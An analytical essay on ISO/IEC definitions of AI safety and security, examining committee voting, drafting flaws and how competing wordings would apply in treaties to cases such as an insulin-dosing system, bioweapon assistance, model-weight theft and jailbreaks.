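# ISO/IEC definitions of AI safety and security as a common vocabulary for agreements between states

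## The ISO/IEC vocabulary for AI and the bodies that write it

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are Geneva-based federations of national standards bodies that publish voluntary technical standards. Since 2018, a joint committee of the two has written standards for artificial intelligence. One of these, ISO/IEC 22989, is a vocabulary with agreed definitions for terms such as *AI system*, *robustness* and *trustworthiness*. Experts from the United States, China and Europe take part in the work.

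States that sign an agreement on AI would need to read its terms the same way, and negotiators could spend a long time defining "safe" or "secure" from scratch. ISO/IEC already has a list of defined terms, written by a committee in which the standards bodies of the most likely signatories all have a vote. ISO (2022) describes the list's purpose more modestly, as an aid to writing other standards and to communication among "diverse, interested parties or stakeholders". Whether it could also serve in an agreement between states depends on how each definition is worded, who agreed to the wording and how firmly.

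### Who votes

ISO and IEC run their shared work on information technology through Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), which divides it among subcommittees. Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) handles artificial intelligence. JTC 1 resolved to create it in Vladivostok in 2017 and appointed an American, Wael William Diab, as chair, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). SC 42 first met in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, and ISO and IEC completed their approval that May. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) holds the secretariat, which means it supplies the committee manager, who circulates the drafts and runs the ballots.

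The members of SC 42 are national bodies, one per country, with one vote each. ANSI votes for the United States and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) for China. European voting members include DIN for Germany, AFNOR for France, BSI for the United Kingdom, UNI for Italy and NSAI for Ireland. Participating members (P-members) must vote, while observing members (O-members) follow the work. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 P-members and 26 O-members, with more than 800 individual experts between them.

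National bodies vote, not governments, and some are closer to their governments than others. The American body, ANSI, is a private non-profit organisation and the German body, DIN, is a private association, while the Chinese body, SAC, is part of the state. A Chinese vote is therefore closer to a government position than an American one, though neither commits a government to anything.

The European Union's institutions take part in SC 42 as liaisons, which can contribute to the work but cannot vote. ISO lists the European Commission as a category A liaison and the European Parliament as a category C liaison, which contributes at the level of a working group. If the EU signed an agreement built on these definitions, it would be accepting wording that DIN and AFNOR had voted on but its own institutions had not.

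Working groups draft the documents. WG 1, on foundational standards, maintains the vocabulary. Paul Cotton of Canada led it from its start until the end of 2024, and Marta Janczarski of Ireland leads it now. WG 3, on trustworthiness, has an Irish convenor, and WG 5, on computational approaches, has a Chinese one. Each document also has a project editor, who drafts the text but does not have the final say over it. Wei Wei of Germany edits the draft amendment to the vocabulary. Xiaoqi Cao of China edits the specification on controllability, which is the capacity of a human or other external agent to intervene in a system's functioning.

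### From proposal to International Standard

A project begins as a new work item proposal. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' rules of procedure, the proposal needs a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting, and in a committee of this size at least five P-members must commit to participating actively. A working group then writes a working draft. The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) explains to its experts that from the next stage on, drafts go to all member countries, and each country forms its opinion in a national "mirror committee". These drafts are, in order, the committee draft, the draft International Standard (DIS) and the final draft (FDIS). The committee can skip the FDIS if the DIS passes without technical changes.

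ISO (2026) gives the threshold for both the DIS and the FDIS as approval by at least 75% of the member bodies casting a vote. Under the more exact rule in the Directives, two-thirds of the P-members voting must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. If all 49 P-members of SC 42 voted and nobody else did, a draft could pass with twelve negative votes but not with thirteen.

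So neither ANSI nor SAC can veto a definition. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that the committee, meeting at Versailles in October 2024, agreed to ballot a proposed framework for describing machine-learning models, with a Chinese project editor, although the United States and the United Kingdom objected and seven countries abstained. It also sent forward an Indian-edited proposal on the quality of generative AI's output over objections from Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. These decisions only opened ballots, in which the proposals still needed a two-thirds majority. But they show that "consensus" in the committee falls well short of unanimity, and a state that adopted ISO/IEC definitions wholesale could be adopting some that its own national body had opposed.

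Other kinds of document have lower bars. A Technical Specification needs two-thirds of the P-members voting and has no wider ballot. A Technical Report needs only a simple majority, and it informs without setting requirements. The difference matters here because the terms an agreement would most likely want lie scattered over documents of different rank:

| Document | Type | Year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
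| ISO/IEC 22989 | International Standard | 2022 | AI concepts and terminology |
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | Technical Report | 2020 | Overview of trustworthiness in AI |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Technical Specification | 2022 | Vocabulary of trustworthiness |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International Standard | 2023 | Requirements for an organisation's AI management system |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | International Standard | 2023 | Guidance on managing AI risk |
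| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Technical Report | 2021 | Overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | International Standard | 2023 | Formal (mathematical) methods for assessing that robustness |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Technical Specification | 2024 | Controllability of automated AI systems |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical Report | 2024 | Functional safety and AI systems |
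| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Guide for writers of standards | 2014 | How to treat safety in any standard |
| ISO/IEC 27000 | International Standard | 2018 | Overview and vocabulary of information security management |

Some of these documents come from outside SC 42. A separate JTC 1 working group on trustworthiness wrote TS 5723, the subcommittee on information security wrote 27000, and ISO and IEC jointly wrote Guide 51 for all their committees to use.

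### How an entry works

The central document is ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). Its third clause defines terms in numbered entries, arranged in seven groups, and the later clauses discuss the concepts in prose.

Entry 3.1.23 defines *model* as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, process or data". A source line below the definition cites an older standard on simulated environments, ISO/IEC 18023-1:2006, and records that SC 42 added the words "or data". Many entries also have numbered notes, which can give examples or explain usage, but the definition has to be complete without them.

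The definition of *model* has no opening article or full stop because the Directives require a definition to take a form that can replace the term in its context. Replacing the term with its definition in any sentence should leave the sentence grammatical and its meaning unchanged. This test is very useful for anyone drafting an obligation, because it shows what the obligation covers.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a draft amendment to the vocabulary, defines *generative AI* as the field of "research and development of mechanisms, methodologies and applications of generative AI systems". If a treaty obliged its parties to "restrict generative AI", then under this definition they would have promised to restrict research and development, which may be far more than they intended, and would have promised nothing about running a finished product. They probably would have wanted the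 term *generative AI system*, which has its own entry.

The draft defines *token* as a "unit of content that an AI model treats as semantically meaningful", so the unit depends on the model. This would create a different problem for an agreement that set a threshold by the number of tokens in a training run. Two developers could train on the same text, divide it up differently and report different totals, and both would be correct under the definition.

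The definitions also build on one another. An *AI model* is a model "used in an AI system", and a *foundation model* is an AI model that "can be used for or readily adapted to a wide range of tasks". An agreement that borrowed the definition of *foundation model* would therefore also import those of *AI model*, *model* and *AI system*, and any later change to *model* would also change the meaning of *AI model* and *foundation model*. None of these definitions specifies how wide a "wide range" is.

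### The present state of ISO/IEC 22989

ISO and IEC published the vocabulary in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In April 2023, SC 42 backed a request to make it available free of charge, and the reseller Intertek Inform now lists the 60-page ISO/IEC text as free in English and French. This is a real advantage, because ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, and a treaty whose key terms people had to pay to read would be awkward to defend in a parliament.

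The catalogue also shows a corrected version from December 2025. It corrects only the French text, ISO/IEC's *Technologies de l'information — Intelligence artificielle — Concepts et terminologie relatifs à l'intelligence artificielle* (2022); the English is unchanged since 2022. The French text translates *trustworthiness* as *crédibilité*, which shows that a shared vocabulary needs translating even between the languages in which ISO publishes.

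Amendment 1 is meant to bring the vocabulary into the period of generative AI. National bodies voted on the draft from 25 August to 17 November 2025. It adds 17 entries:

- general terms: *AI model*, *generative AI*, *generative AI system*, *probability distribution*, *retrieval-augmented generation system* (one that looks up existing data to inform its output) and *token*;
- machine learning: *attention*, *self-attention*, *foundation model*, *large language model* and *self-supervised machine learning*;
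- neural networks: *generative adversarial network*, *variational autoencoder*, *diffusion model* and two separate entries for *transformer*;
- language processing: *prompt*.

None of the 17 terms concerns safety, security or control. The draft describes "AI alignment" and "safety alignment" in two sentences added to the clause on societal impact, but it has no entry for either. The same is true of hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection, which a catalogue summary of the draft, ISO/IEC (2025), lists among its topics. States that wanted an agreement to oblige developers to resist jailbreaks would find the word in the amended standard, but no definition that could replace it.

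The draft is also rougher than a legal text should be. It defines *prompt* as an input that gives instructions "on how to process the input", so the input appears to be instructions about itself. A note under *foundation model* cites entry 3.3.20 for self-supervised learning, but that is the entry for *large language model*; self-supervised learning is at 3.3.22. Editors catch such errors before publication, and the draft carries a warning that it may change, so it should not be cited as settled until it is published as an amendment.

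The amendment's publication date is uncertain. In a resolution of April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) set a target of 26 October 2026. The ballot opened earlier than planned, as the resolution had scheduled even the preceding committee-draft consultation for October 2025. Yet in June 2026 ISO's catalogue still listed the amendment as under development, and the last stage it recorded was the close of voting in November 2025. A European catalogue gives 17 March 2027 as the publication date of the European version.

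The second amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* (2025), has no specific topic in its title, while the first amendment's title names generative AI. SC 42 registered the project on 26 October 2025 and assigned it to WG 1. It too was still in development in mid-2026, with no public list of terms. Based on these records, the text that an agreement could cite in late 2026 is the English version of July 2022, which has no entry for *foundation model* or *large language model*.

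### Canada's complaint, and a second dictionary

In August 2024 Canada's national body submitted the *Canadian National Body contribution on the implementation of a terminology coordination process* to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Canada wrote that the number of projects was growing fast and that inconsistent terminology "can lead to confusion, reduced interoperability, and increased complexity", especially where AI standards overlap with other fields such as functional safety. Germany and France had raised the same concern in April 2023. Canada asked for a standing process to oversee terms and definitions in every project from first draft to approval, with clear accountability across all the working groups.

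The paper is general and names no pair of conflicting definitions, so it does not show how bad the problem is. Still, three national bodies with long experience of the committee thought the problem worth a formal contribution, and the committee did not dispute the point.

Canada got less at Versailles that October than it had asked for. A short-term group on terminology met and produced material, which ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 handed to WG 1 with a request for recommendations by the following April. WG 1 was also to plan an expert review of ISO/IEC 22989, to take place 18 months before the standard's regular ISO review in 2027. The committee manager was to consider adding terminology to the training of project editors, and to ask ISO for a feature in its drafting software that would collect the terms each standard imports from others. These measures are sensible, but none of them lets anyone stop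 a project from defining a word its own way. Meanwhile the committee's active projects rose from 44 in its 2024 plan to 61 in its 2025 plan, and WG 1's road map lists "continuous monitoring of terminology and concepts" as a task for the next three years.

The Versailles meeting also appointed two liaison representatives, one Japanese and one Canadian, to WG 15, the working group rewriting a much larger vocabulary. This is ISO/IEC 2382, JTC 1's general vocabulary of information technology, which dates from the early 1970s and has about 5,000 entries. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Vocabulary* (2026) lists members of the group from the national bodies of the United States, China, Germany and France, but not from the British one. The planned parts include one on artificial intelligence, which will also cover artificial general intelligence, one on reliability and trustworthiness, and one on IT security.

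All of these subjects already have definitions elsewhere in the ISO/IEC catalogue. WG 15's mandate requires it to coordinate with the subcommittees, and it has written guidance on homographs, words with more than one meaning, so there is a fair chance it will adopt existing entries where it can. If it does not, JTC 1 will have two official definitions for some AI terms, and an agreement that referred to "the ISO/IEC definition" of one of them would not specify which definition applies. The earliest parts of the new dictionary have target dates in autumn 2028.

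## Safety as tolerable risk or as absence of danger

ISO/IEC 22989 uses the word *safety* but does not define it, so a treaty that required AI systems to be "safe, as defined in ISO/IEC 22989" would refer to a definition that does not exist. The standard's introduction lists safety and security among the properties by which people can compare AI systems, and a note under *trustworthiness* names both as characteristics of a trustworthy system. But neither word has an entry among the eighteen terms on trustworthiness (3.5.1 to 3.5.18). A later clause discusses trustworthiness under headings for eight properties, including robustness, reliability, resilience and controllability, but has no heading for safety.

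Negotiators would have to look in other documents, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix* shows which. Experts in WG 3 drew it up in about 2022 as a working aid to compare 42 terms across 20 documents. They found definitions of safety in only two, both Technical Reports, and marked each as an "early working definition now deprecated". They marked older definitions of *risk*, *control* and *trustworthiness* the same way, but ISO/IEC 22989 contained replacements for those terms and none for safety. The matrix is not binding, so "deprecated" records the experts' view and not a decision of the committee.

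### Three wordings

The two definitions in the matrix, and a third from outside SC 42, read as follows:

- TR 24028 (2020), the ISO/IEC overview of trustworthiness in AI, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The wording comes from Guide 51.
- TR 29119-11 (2020), on testing AI-based systems, defines it as an "expectation that a system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state" of danger to "human life, health, property, or the environment". The source is ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, a standard on how organisations develop and maintain software.
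- TS 5723, ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), repeats the definition from 12207 but replaces the opening words with "property of a system such that it does not".

Under the Guide 51 wording, someone estimates a system's risk, someone decides how much risk is tolerable, and the system is safe if the estimated risk does not exceed the tolerable level. A system that kills people can therefore still count as safe if the deaths are rare enough.

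The wording from 12207 contains no such comparison. It also covers danger as well as injury, so a near miss could show that a system was unsafe. Read literally, it is much stricter than Guide 51, because a system would fail if any use put a life in danger. But the definition does not specify how likely an injury must be before a person is "endangered", so that word could be interpreted as including a threshold. The test also applies only "under defined conditions", and someone has to specify those conditions.

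The change from "expectation" to "property" would alter what a state had promised if it had agreed to deploy only safe systems. Its compliance would depend on how the systems behaved rather than on what officials believed. Suppose a government tests a model that controls a city's water supply, finds no fault and approves it, and a year later the model poisons the supply. If safety is an expectation, the model was safe on the day of approval because everyone expected it to do no harm, and the definition does not require that expectation to be reasonable. If safety is a property, the model was never safe and the government was mistaken.

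TS 5723 explains that, where ISO and IEC already had several definitions of a term, it uses the one that best fits the context of trustworthiness. The choice of 12207's definition of safety over Guide 51's was therefore probably deliberate. NIST, the American standards agency, later took its own definition of safety from TS 5723. SC 42 chose the other definition for TR 5469, its report on functional safety, which appeared in 2024, two years after TS 5723. TR 5469 applies the terms of ISO/IEC 22989, but that vocabulary has no entry for safety, so the report adds one. It again defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", this time citing IEC 61508, the main standard on functional safety. Both wordings are therefore in force in the ISO/IEC catalogue, and "the ISO/IEC definition of safety" could mean either.

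Even the Guide 51 definition of safety can change meaning when a document copies it without the definitions around it. TR 24028 takes *safety* from Guide 51 but takes *risk* from the management standard ISO 31000, where it means the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Combining the two definitions makes safety freedom from intolerable effects of uncertainty on objectives, which could include missing a sales target. The definition in the guide's first edition, "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" (ISO/IEC, 1990), would have avoided this problem because it mentions harm explicitly. TR 5469 avoids it by printing both definitions of risk and specifying which one it uses.

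### From harm to tolerable risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), builds its definition of safety in steps. *Harm* includes injuries to people, damage to their health, and damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a "potential source of harm". *Risk* combines the probability and severity of harm. The probability depends on how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. *Tolerable risk* is the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society".

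An AI system that recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes illustrates the steps. The hazard is that the system can recommend too much insulin. Every patient who follows its advice is exposed. The hazardous event is an actual overdose recommendation, and the harm is the coma or death that may follow. A glucose monitor that sounds an alarm gives the patient a chance to avoid that harm. The developer estimates the risk and, if it is not tolerable, reduces it and estimates again. Under the guide, the developer reduces risk first through the design, then through protective devices such as the alarm, and only then through instructions to the user, because people do not always follow instructions.

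According to the guide, all products and systems include hazards, so some risk always remains. It also says that "safe" is commonly misunderstood to mean protected from every hazard. If that is right, few systems would count as safe under a literal reading of TS 5723, unless the defined conditions were very narrow.

ISO/IEC also advises drafters to avoid "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives when they add no useful information, because readers may take them as a promise that there is no risk. A standard should refer to a "protective helmet" rather than a "safety helmet", and to a "slip resistant floor-covering" rather than a safe one. This is good advice for treaties too. An inspector could test whether the parties deploy only AI systems that "refuse to help users make the pathogens listed in Annex A", but a requirement to deploy only "safe AI systems" doesn't specify which systems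 qualify.

### One system, two verdicts

Suppose that the insulin system recommends a dangerous overdose once in 100,000 recommendations. The patient or the monitor catches 95% of these errors, and one in five of the remaining overdoses is fatal. The probability of death per recommendation is then:

1/100,000 × 5/100 × 1/5 = 1/10,000,000

Two states have signed an agreement that defines safety in the words of Guide 51. The system's risk is one death per 10 million recommendations. State A tolerates one death per million, so the system is safe there. State B tolerates only one per 100 million, so the same system is unsafe there, and would stay unsafe until patients and monitors caught 99.5% of the errors instead of 95%. The two governments agree about the definition, the test data and the arithmetic. But if a company in State A exports the system to State B, State B will consider it a breach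 of the agreement, while State A will consider it compliant.

Both states have read the guide correctly. Its ways to determine tolerable risk include the values of society, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and cost effectiveness. State A may have so few doctors that patients would die of wrong doses more often without the system. The definition refers to "society" in the singular and includes no method for settling a difference between two societies.

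The parties could write a numerical limit on risk into the agreement, but they would also have to agree on its unit. A patient who takes three doses a day receives roughly 1,000 recommendations a year, so State A's limit of one death per million recommendations allows each patient a yearly risk of about one in 1,000. A yearly limit of one in 100,000 for each patient would be a hundred times stricter, even though the figure looks looser.

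The tolerable level of risk also changes over time. Guide 51 calls for a review when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable, so an unchanged system could be safe one year and unsafe the next. This is sensible for product standards, but in an agreement between states, a state could fall out of compliance because someone else built a safer product.

TR 5469 defines tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current state of the art", whereas Guide 51 refers to the values of society. TR 5469's definition might suit an international agreement better, since two countries can share a state of the art more easily than they can share values. If the best insulin system on the market caused one death per billion recommendations, State A would find it hard to defend one that caused a hundred per billion. The drawback is that the standard would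 then depend on what the industry has achieved. Where nobody knows how to make a kind of AI system reliable, the state of the art is poor, and a poor system could meet the standard.

TR 5469 lists ALARP, GAMAB and MEM among its abbreviations. These are three older engineering tests for deciding how much risk to accept. ALARP, a British test, requires a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, so the cost of reducing the risk counts. The French GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as good overall as comparable existing ones. MEM, from Germany, ties the limit to the lowest natural death rate in the population. Because the tests use different criteria, they can give different results for the same machine, even among neighbouring countries that trade freely with one another.

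### Functional safety

TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems*, deals with functional safety rather than AI safety in general. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. In a chemical plant, for instance, a sensor detects that the pressure in a reactor is too high and a controller opens a relief valve. The reactor is the "equipment under control", and opening the valve is a "safety function", which brings the equipment to a safe state when a specific hazardous event threatens. Functional safety engineers work out how reliable the sensor, controller and valve need to be, and how to show that they are that reliable.

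ISO/IEC JTC 1 considers three uses of AI that involve safety functions. A developer can put AI inside a safety function, for example to recognise a person in the path of a machine. A conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls. Engineers can also use AI to design safety functions.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but additional methods can make up for what they lack. For Class III, the report states that no known methods could reduce risk sufficiently at the time of publication. It considers deep learning models more likely to fall into Class II or III than Class I. The practical option for Class III is to isolate the AI from the safety function, for example in a sandbox, so that its failures cannot affect the protection.

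This statement is useful to negotiators because if an agreement had required every advanced AI system to meet functional safety standards in 2024, no one would have known how to make some of those systems comply.

The successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will be a Technical Specification rather than a Technical Report. ISO/IEC JTC 1 describes Part 1 as a set of requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

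The texts behind these documents may change as well. TR 5469 takes its definitions of safety and harm from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-4, and IEC (2025) put a draft third edition to a vote of national committees between February and May 2025. Guide 51 has been under periodic review since October 2024, according to its catalogue entry. IEC still builds on the guide, and its *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) supplements it. But an agreement that adopted the Guide 51 definition now would be adopting a 2014 text that may be revised.

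### A biological weapon and a model that works as designed

The insulin system is an easy case because it does harm by making a mistake. It is harder to say whether a general-purpose model is unsafe when it makes no mistake but helps someone who intends to build a weapon. Suppose a user with a valid, paid account asks the model about growing and handling a virus, and its clear, accurate answers solve problems that had been holding the user back. Nobody has broken into anything, and the model has answered questions well, as its developer built it to do.

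There is a strong argument that a model that can help to cause an epidemic is a hazard under ISO/IEC Guide 51, meaning a potential source of harm. An epidemic damages people's health, and the guide's definition of *harm* does not require an accident, a malfunction or an innocent user. The guide requires drafters to consider both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". A developer that tests its models for help with biological weapons before release can hardly call such misuse unforeseeable. It might not even count as misuse, because Guide 51 defines intended use by the information supplied with the product. If a company advertises a model as an assistant for biology, then answering questions about viruses is an intended use, whatever the user plans to do with the answers.

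TS 5723 can also cover this case, and at an earlier stage, because lives are arguably in danger once the user has a working method, before anyone has released anything. If the parties define the conditions to include hostile users, a model that supplies the method is not safe under the TS 5723 definition.

A government that wanted to avoid this conclusion could also find support in the ISO/IEC texts. Guide 51 came from a joint group of ISO's committee on consumer policy and IEC's advisory committee on safety. Its note on predictable behaviour gives children, elderly people and people with disabilities as examples, and elsewhere it refers drafters to the collective experience of a product's users. The guide was evidently written with a view to people who use products carelessly or cannot understand the danger, not a trained biologist who plans a massacre. TR 24028 supports the same reading,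 because its clause on safety states the expectation that AI systems will not cause any "unintentional harm", and here the user, at least, intends the harm.

The phrase "lead to" allows another argument that the model is safe. The model supplied information, but a person then chose to build a weapon, and lawyers often treat a free and deliberate act of that kind as breaking the chain of causation. The phrase "defined conditions" may allow the easiest argument, because TS 5723 does not specify who defines them. If the developer does, it can limit them to use that complies with its terms of service, which forbid weapons work. The model is then safe by definition, because every dangerous use falls outside the conditions.

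On balance, the broad reading of Guide 51 is better. The definition of harm is complete without reference to intention, the examples in the note do not limit it, and "unintentional" appears only in the discussion section of a Technical Report, which sets no requirements. The broad reading of TS 5723 is less certain because it depends on conditions that the definition does not specify. An agreement that used the TS 5723 wording would need to state that these conditions include deliberate misuse by people with authorised access. It should probably state this under the Guide 51 wording too, since a government accused of a breach will argue for the narrow reading if that helps its case.

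Even if everyone accepted that the case was covered, the tolerable-risk test would be hard to apply. The two states disagreed only about the limit for the insulin system, but here they could disagree about the risk itself, even with the same limit. Suppose both tolerate one expected death a year from the model. State A puts the yearly probability that the model enables an attack killing a million people at one in 10 million, which gives 0.1 expected deaths. State B puts it at one in 10,000, which gives 100. Records of insulin overdoses could settle such a dispute, but there is no comparable record of epidemics that began with help from an AI model.

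Functional safety contributes little to this case. It assesses whether a protective function works when needed, so it has nothing to assess in a model without one. If the developer has added a filter to block dangerous answers about biology, the filter somewhat resembles a safety function, with refusal as the safe state, and an engineer could ask how often it fails. But the answer would not show whether the developer should have released the model.

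### Harm that builds up slowly

Social harm is even harder to fit into the definitions. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could make each of them a little less willing to trust news they disagree with. No single conversation would injure anyone, but after ten years people in a country might no longer be able to agree on who won an election.

Some ISO/IEC texts would support calling this a safety problem. The safety clause in TR 24028 covers intangible harm and gives harm "to social and cultural environments" as an example. If "environment" in the definition of harm includes the social environment, the chatbot is a hazard. Guide 51 notes that safety aspects can extend to long-term health consequences, so damage to users' mental health could count even if it took years to appear. ISO/IEC 25389 (2025), *The safe framework*, addresses risks from content and conduct on digital services.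 A catalogue summary of the standard lists Guide 51 and TS 5723 among the related documents.

But the passage on social environments is commentary, and TR 24028's definition of harm is copied from Guide 51 and contains no reference to society or culture. TR 5469 is narrower still, since its definition begins with "physical injury". SC 42 also put societal concerns in a separate document, TR 24368 (2022). A summary of that report lists "safety and security" as one theme beside fairness, privacy and human control of technology. Listing safety as one social concern among several would be odd if safety already included social harm.

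The structure of the definitions is a bigger obstacle than their vocabulary. Guide 51 estimates risk through hazardous events, and safety in TS 5723 depends on whether the system leads to a state of danger. Slow social harm has no obvious event and no clear moment when such a state begins. Each conversation with an AI system adds a risk so small that any government would tolerate it, and a test that examines uses one at a time would pass them all.

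The Guide 51 test is also circular. Tolerable risk depends on the current values of society, and a chatbot that talks to most of the population every day can change those values. If users gradually come to accept the harm it does to them, the tolerable level of risk rises with the harm, and the system still meets the definition of safe. Parties that wanted to cover this kind of harm would do better to give it a separate clause with a measure fixed in advance, such as a yearly survey of trust in election results, than to rely on the word *safety*.

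## Security as protection of information or resistance to attack

ISO/IEC 22989 has no entry for *security* either, but three other ISO/IEC documents offer a definition:

| Document | Definition | What it protects | What can breach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24028 (2020) | The degree to which a system protects information, so that others have the "degree of data access appropriate to their types and levels of authorization" | Data | Any access that does not match a person's or system's authorisation |
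| ISO/IEC 27000 | "preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability of information" (the full term is *information security*) | Information | Anyone or anything, including an accident |
| TS 5723 (2022) | Resistance against "intentional, unauthorized act(s) designed to cause harm or damage to a system" | A system | Someone who means to do harm |

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 took the definition of security in TR 24028 from ISO/IEC 25010:2011, a software quality standard, and the definition does not mention attackers. Under this definition, a system is less secure if wrongly set permissions let a clerk at an AI company open the salary file, even if the clerk never does. A system is also less secure if an inspector who has a right to see a developer's test logs cannot open them, because the inspector lacks the appropriate degree of access.

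SC 42's experts marked this definition as deprecated in their matrix, which contains no other definition of security. ISO/IEC (2023) then replaced the 2011 quality standard with a new edition. The new definition, as quoted by the software architecture project arc42, adds that a product must "defend against attack patterns by malicious actors". The definition in TR 24028 does not mention attackers.

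Information security in ISO/IEC 27000 has three parts. Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people, entities or processes. Integrity means that it is accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised users can get it when they need it. The 2025 draft of the standard's current edition lists human error, fire and flood among the threats, alongside espionage and sabotage (ISO/IEC, 2025). Information security can therefore fail without an attacker, as it would if a flood destroyed the only copy of a developer's test records.

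The definition in TS 5723 is much narrower. It comes from ISO/IEC 23643, a standard on tools for checking software, and covers only acts that are intentional, unauthorised and meant to cause harm or damage. A flood meets none of these conditions, and an intruder who only wants to look around meets only the first two.

The conditions are also hard to apply when the intruder is an AI system. TR 24028 covers access by "other products or systems", and ISO/IEC 27000 covers unauthorised "processes", so an AI agent that reads files without permission breaches security under both definitions. Under TS 5723, someone would first have to establish that the agent acted intentionally and that its act was designed to do harm. Two governments could disagree about whether software can intend anything, and therefore about whether one of them had broken the agreement.

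TS 5723 also contains the ISO/IEC 27000 definition, in a separate entry for *information security*, so a drafter who left out the word "information" would switch to the other definition in the same document. Other ISO/IEC standards word the definition differently. A glossary from the software company Squoring quotes ISO/IEC 15026 as defining security as protection from "accidental or malicious" access, use, modification, destruction or disclosure. That definition covers the parts of a system, as the one in TS 5723 does, but it also includes accidents, as the one in ISO/IEC 27000 does.

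### Stolen weights, a persuaded model and a hacked hospital

Consider three incidents that governments might want an agreement to prevent. In one, a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. In another, a customer with a valid account talks a model out of its refusals, which is commonly called a jailbreak. In the last, a criminal with a valid account gets a model's help to break into a hospital's network, without having to trick the model at all, and then locks the patient records for ransom. The table gives the answer under each definition to the question of whether the security of the AI system has failed:

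| Incident | TR 24028 | ISO/IEC 27000 | TS 5723 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Yes | Yes, its confidentiality | Doubtful |
| Authorised user talks a model out of its refusals | Only if the answer counts as data the user may not have | Only if the answer discloses confidential information | Only if the user aims to harm a system |
| Use of a model to attack a third party | No | No | Probably not |

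The theft of the weights clearly falls under the two definitions that protect information, because weights are data and the thief has no right to them. TS 5723 is harder to apply. The theft is intentional and unauthorised, but copying a file does not change how the system works, and the thief probably wants to use the model, not damage it. A lawyer could argue that "to a system" modifies only "damage", so that "harm" can include the owner's commercial loss. The grammar allows both readings, so states that adopted this definition might find that it does not cover the theft they most wanted to prevent.

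In the jailbreak, the customer is authorised to use the model, and the answer need not reveal any of the company's secrets. The definition in TR 24028 concerns access that varies with a person's authorisation, whereas the model refuses every customer a recipe for a nerve agent. This weakens the argument that refusals are a form of access control because they let the customer ask about chemistry but not receive the recipe. The argument is stronger if the answer reveals something the developer holds in confidence, such as another customer's data. That would also breach confidentiality under ISO/IEC 27000.

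TS 5723 has an advantage here because it applies the word "unauthorized" to acts rather than people. A customer who breaks the terms of service commits an unauthorised act, even with a valid account. The act must also be intended to harm a system. A customer who wants malware to disable a power station meets this condition, while one who wants an amusing screenshot does not, though both may type the same words. A customer who wants the nerve agent might not meet it either, because that person aims to harm people rather than a system.

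In the hospital case, the hospital's security has failed, but the model's own data and functions are untouched. The model would count as insecure only on a very literal reading of TS 5723, which refers to harm to "a system" rather than "the system". On that reading, a model is secure only if it resists acts designed to harm any system, including the hospital's. This is unconvincing, because resistance normally means a system's resistance to attacks on itself. An agreement that obliged each party to keep its systems secure could therefore put the hospital's government in breach, but not the government of the country where the model ran.

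The definitions of safety would not always fill this gap. If patients die because doctors cannot open their records, the broad reading of Guide 51 covers the harm. But if the criminal uses the model to copy a foreign ministry's correspondence, nobody is injured, and it is hard to identify any damage to property or the environment. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the model would then have failed in neither safety nor security, although the ministry would surely regard the incident as serious.

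### Direction of harm

Engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear plants distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns the harm the surroundings may do to the system. They call this the classical sense of the terms and note that AI researchers use "safety" much more widely.

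The contrast fits the ISO/IEC texts fairly well. Guide 51 deals with harm to people, property and the environment, and TS 5723 with harm to a system. Under this contrast, the model's part in the hospital case is clearly a matter of safety, because the harm runs from the model to the outside world. It makes no difference that a criminal started the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby write that safety analysis must consider consequences that begin with "rogue users" as well as with faults inside the system.

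But a security breach can cause an accident. If an intruder changes the insulin system's code so that it recommends overdoses, the surroundings have harmed the system and the system has then harmed the patient. An agreement that assigned safety to one inspectorate and security to another would have to specify which one investigates such a case, because each could reasonably leave it to the other.

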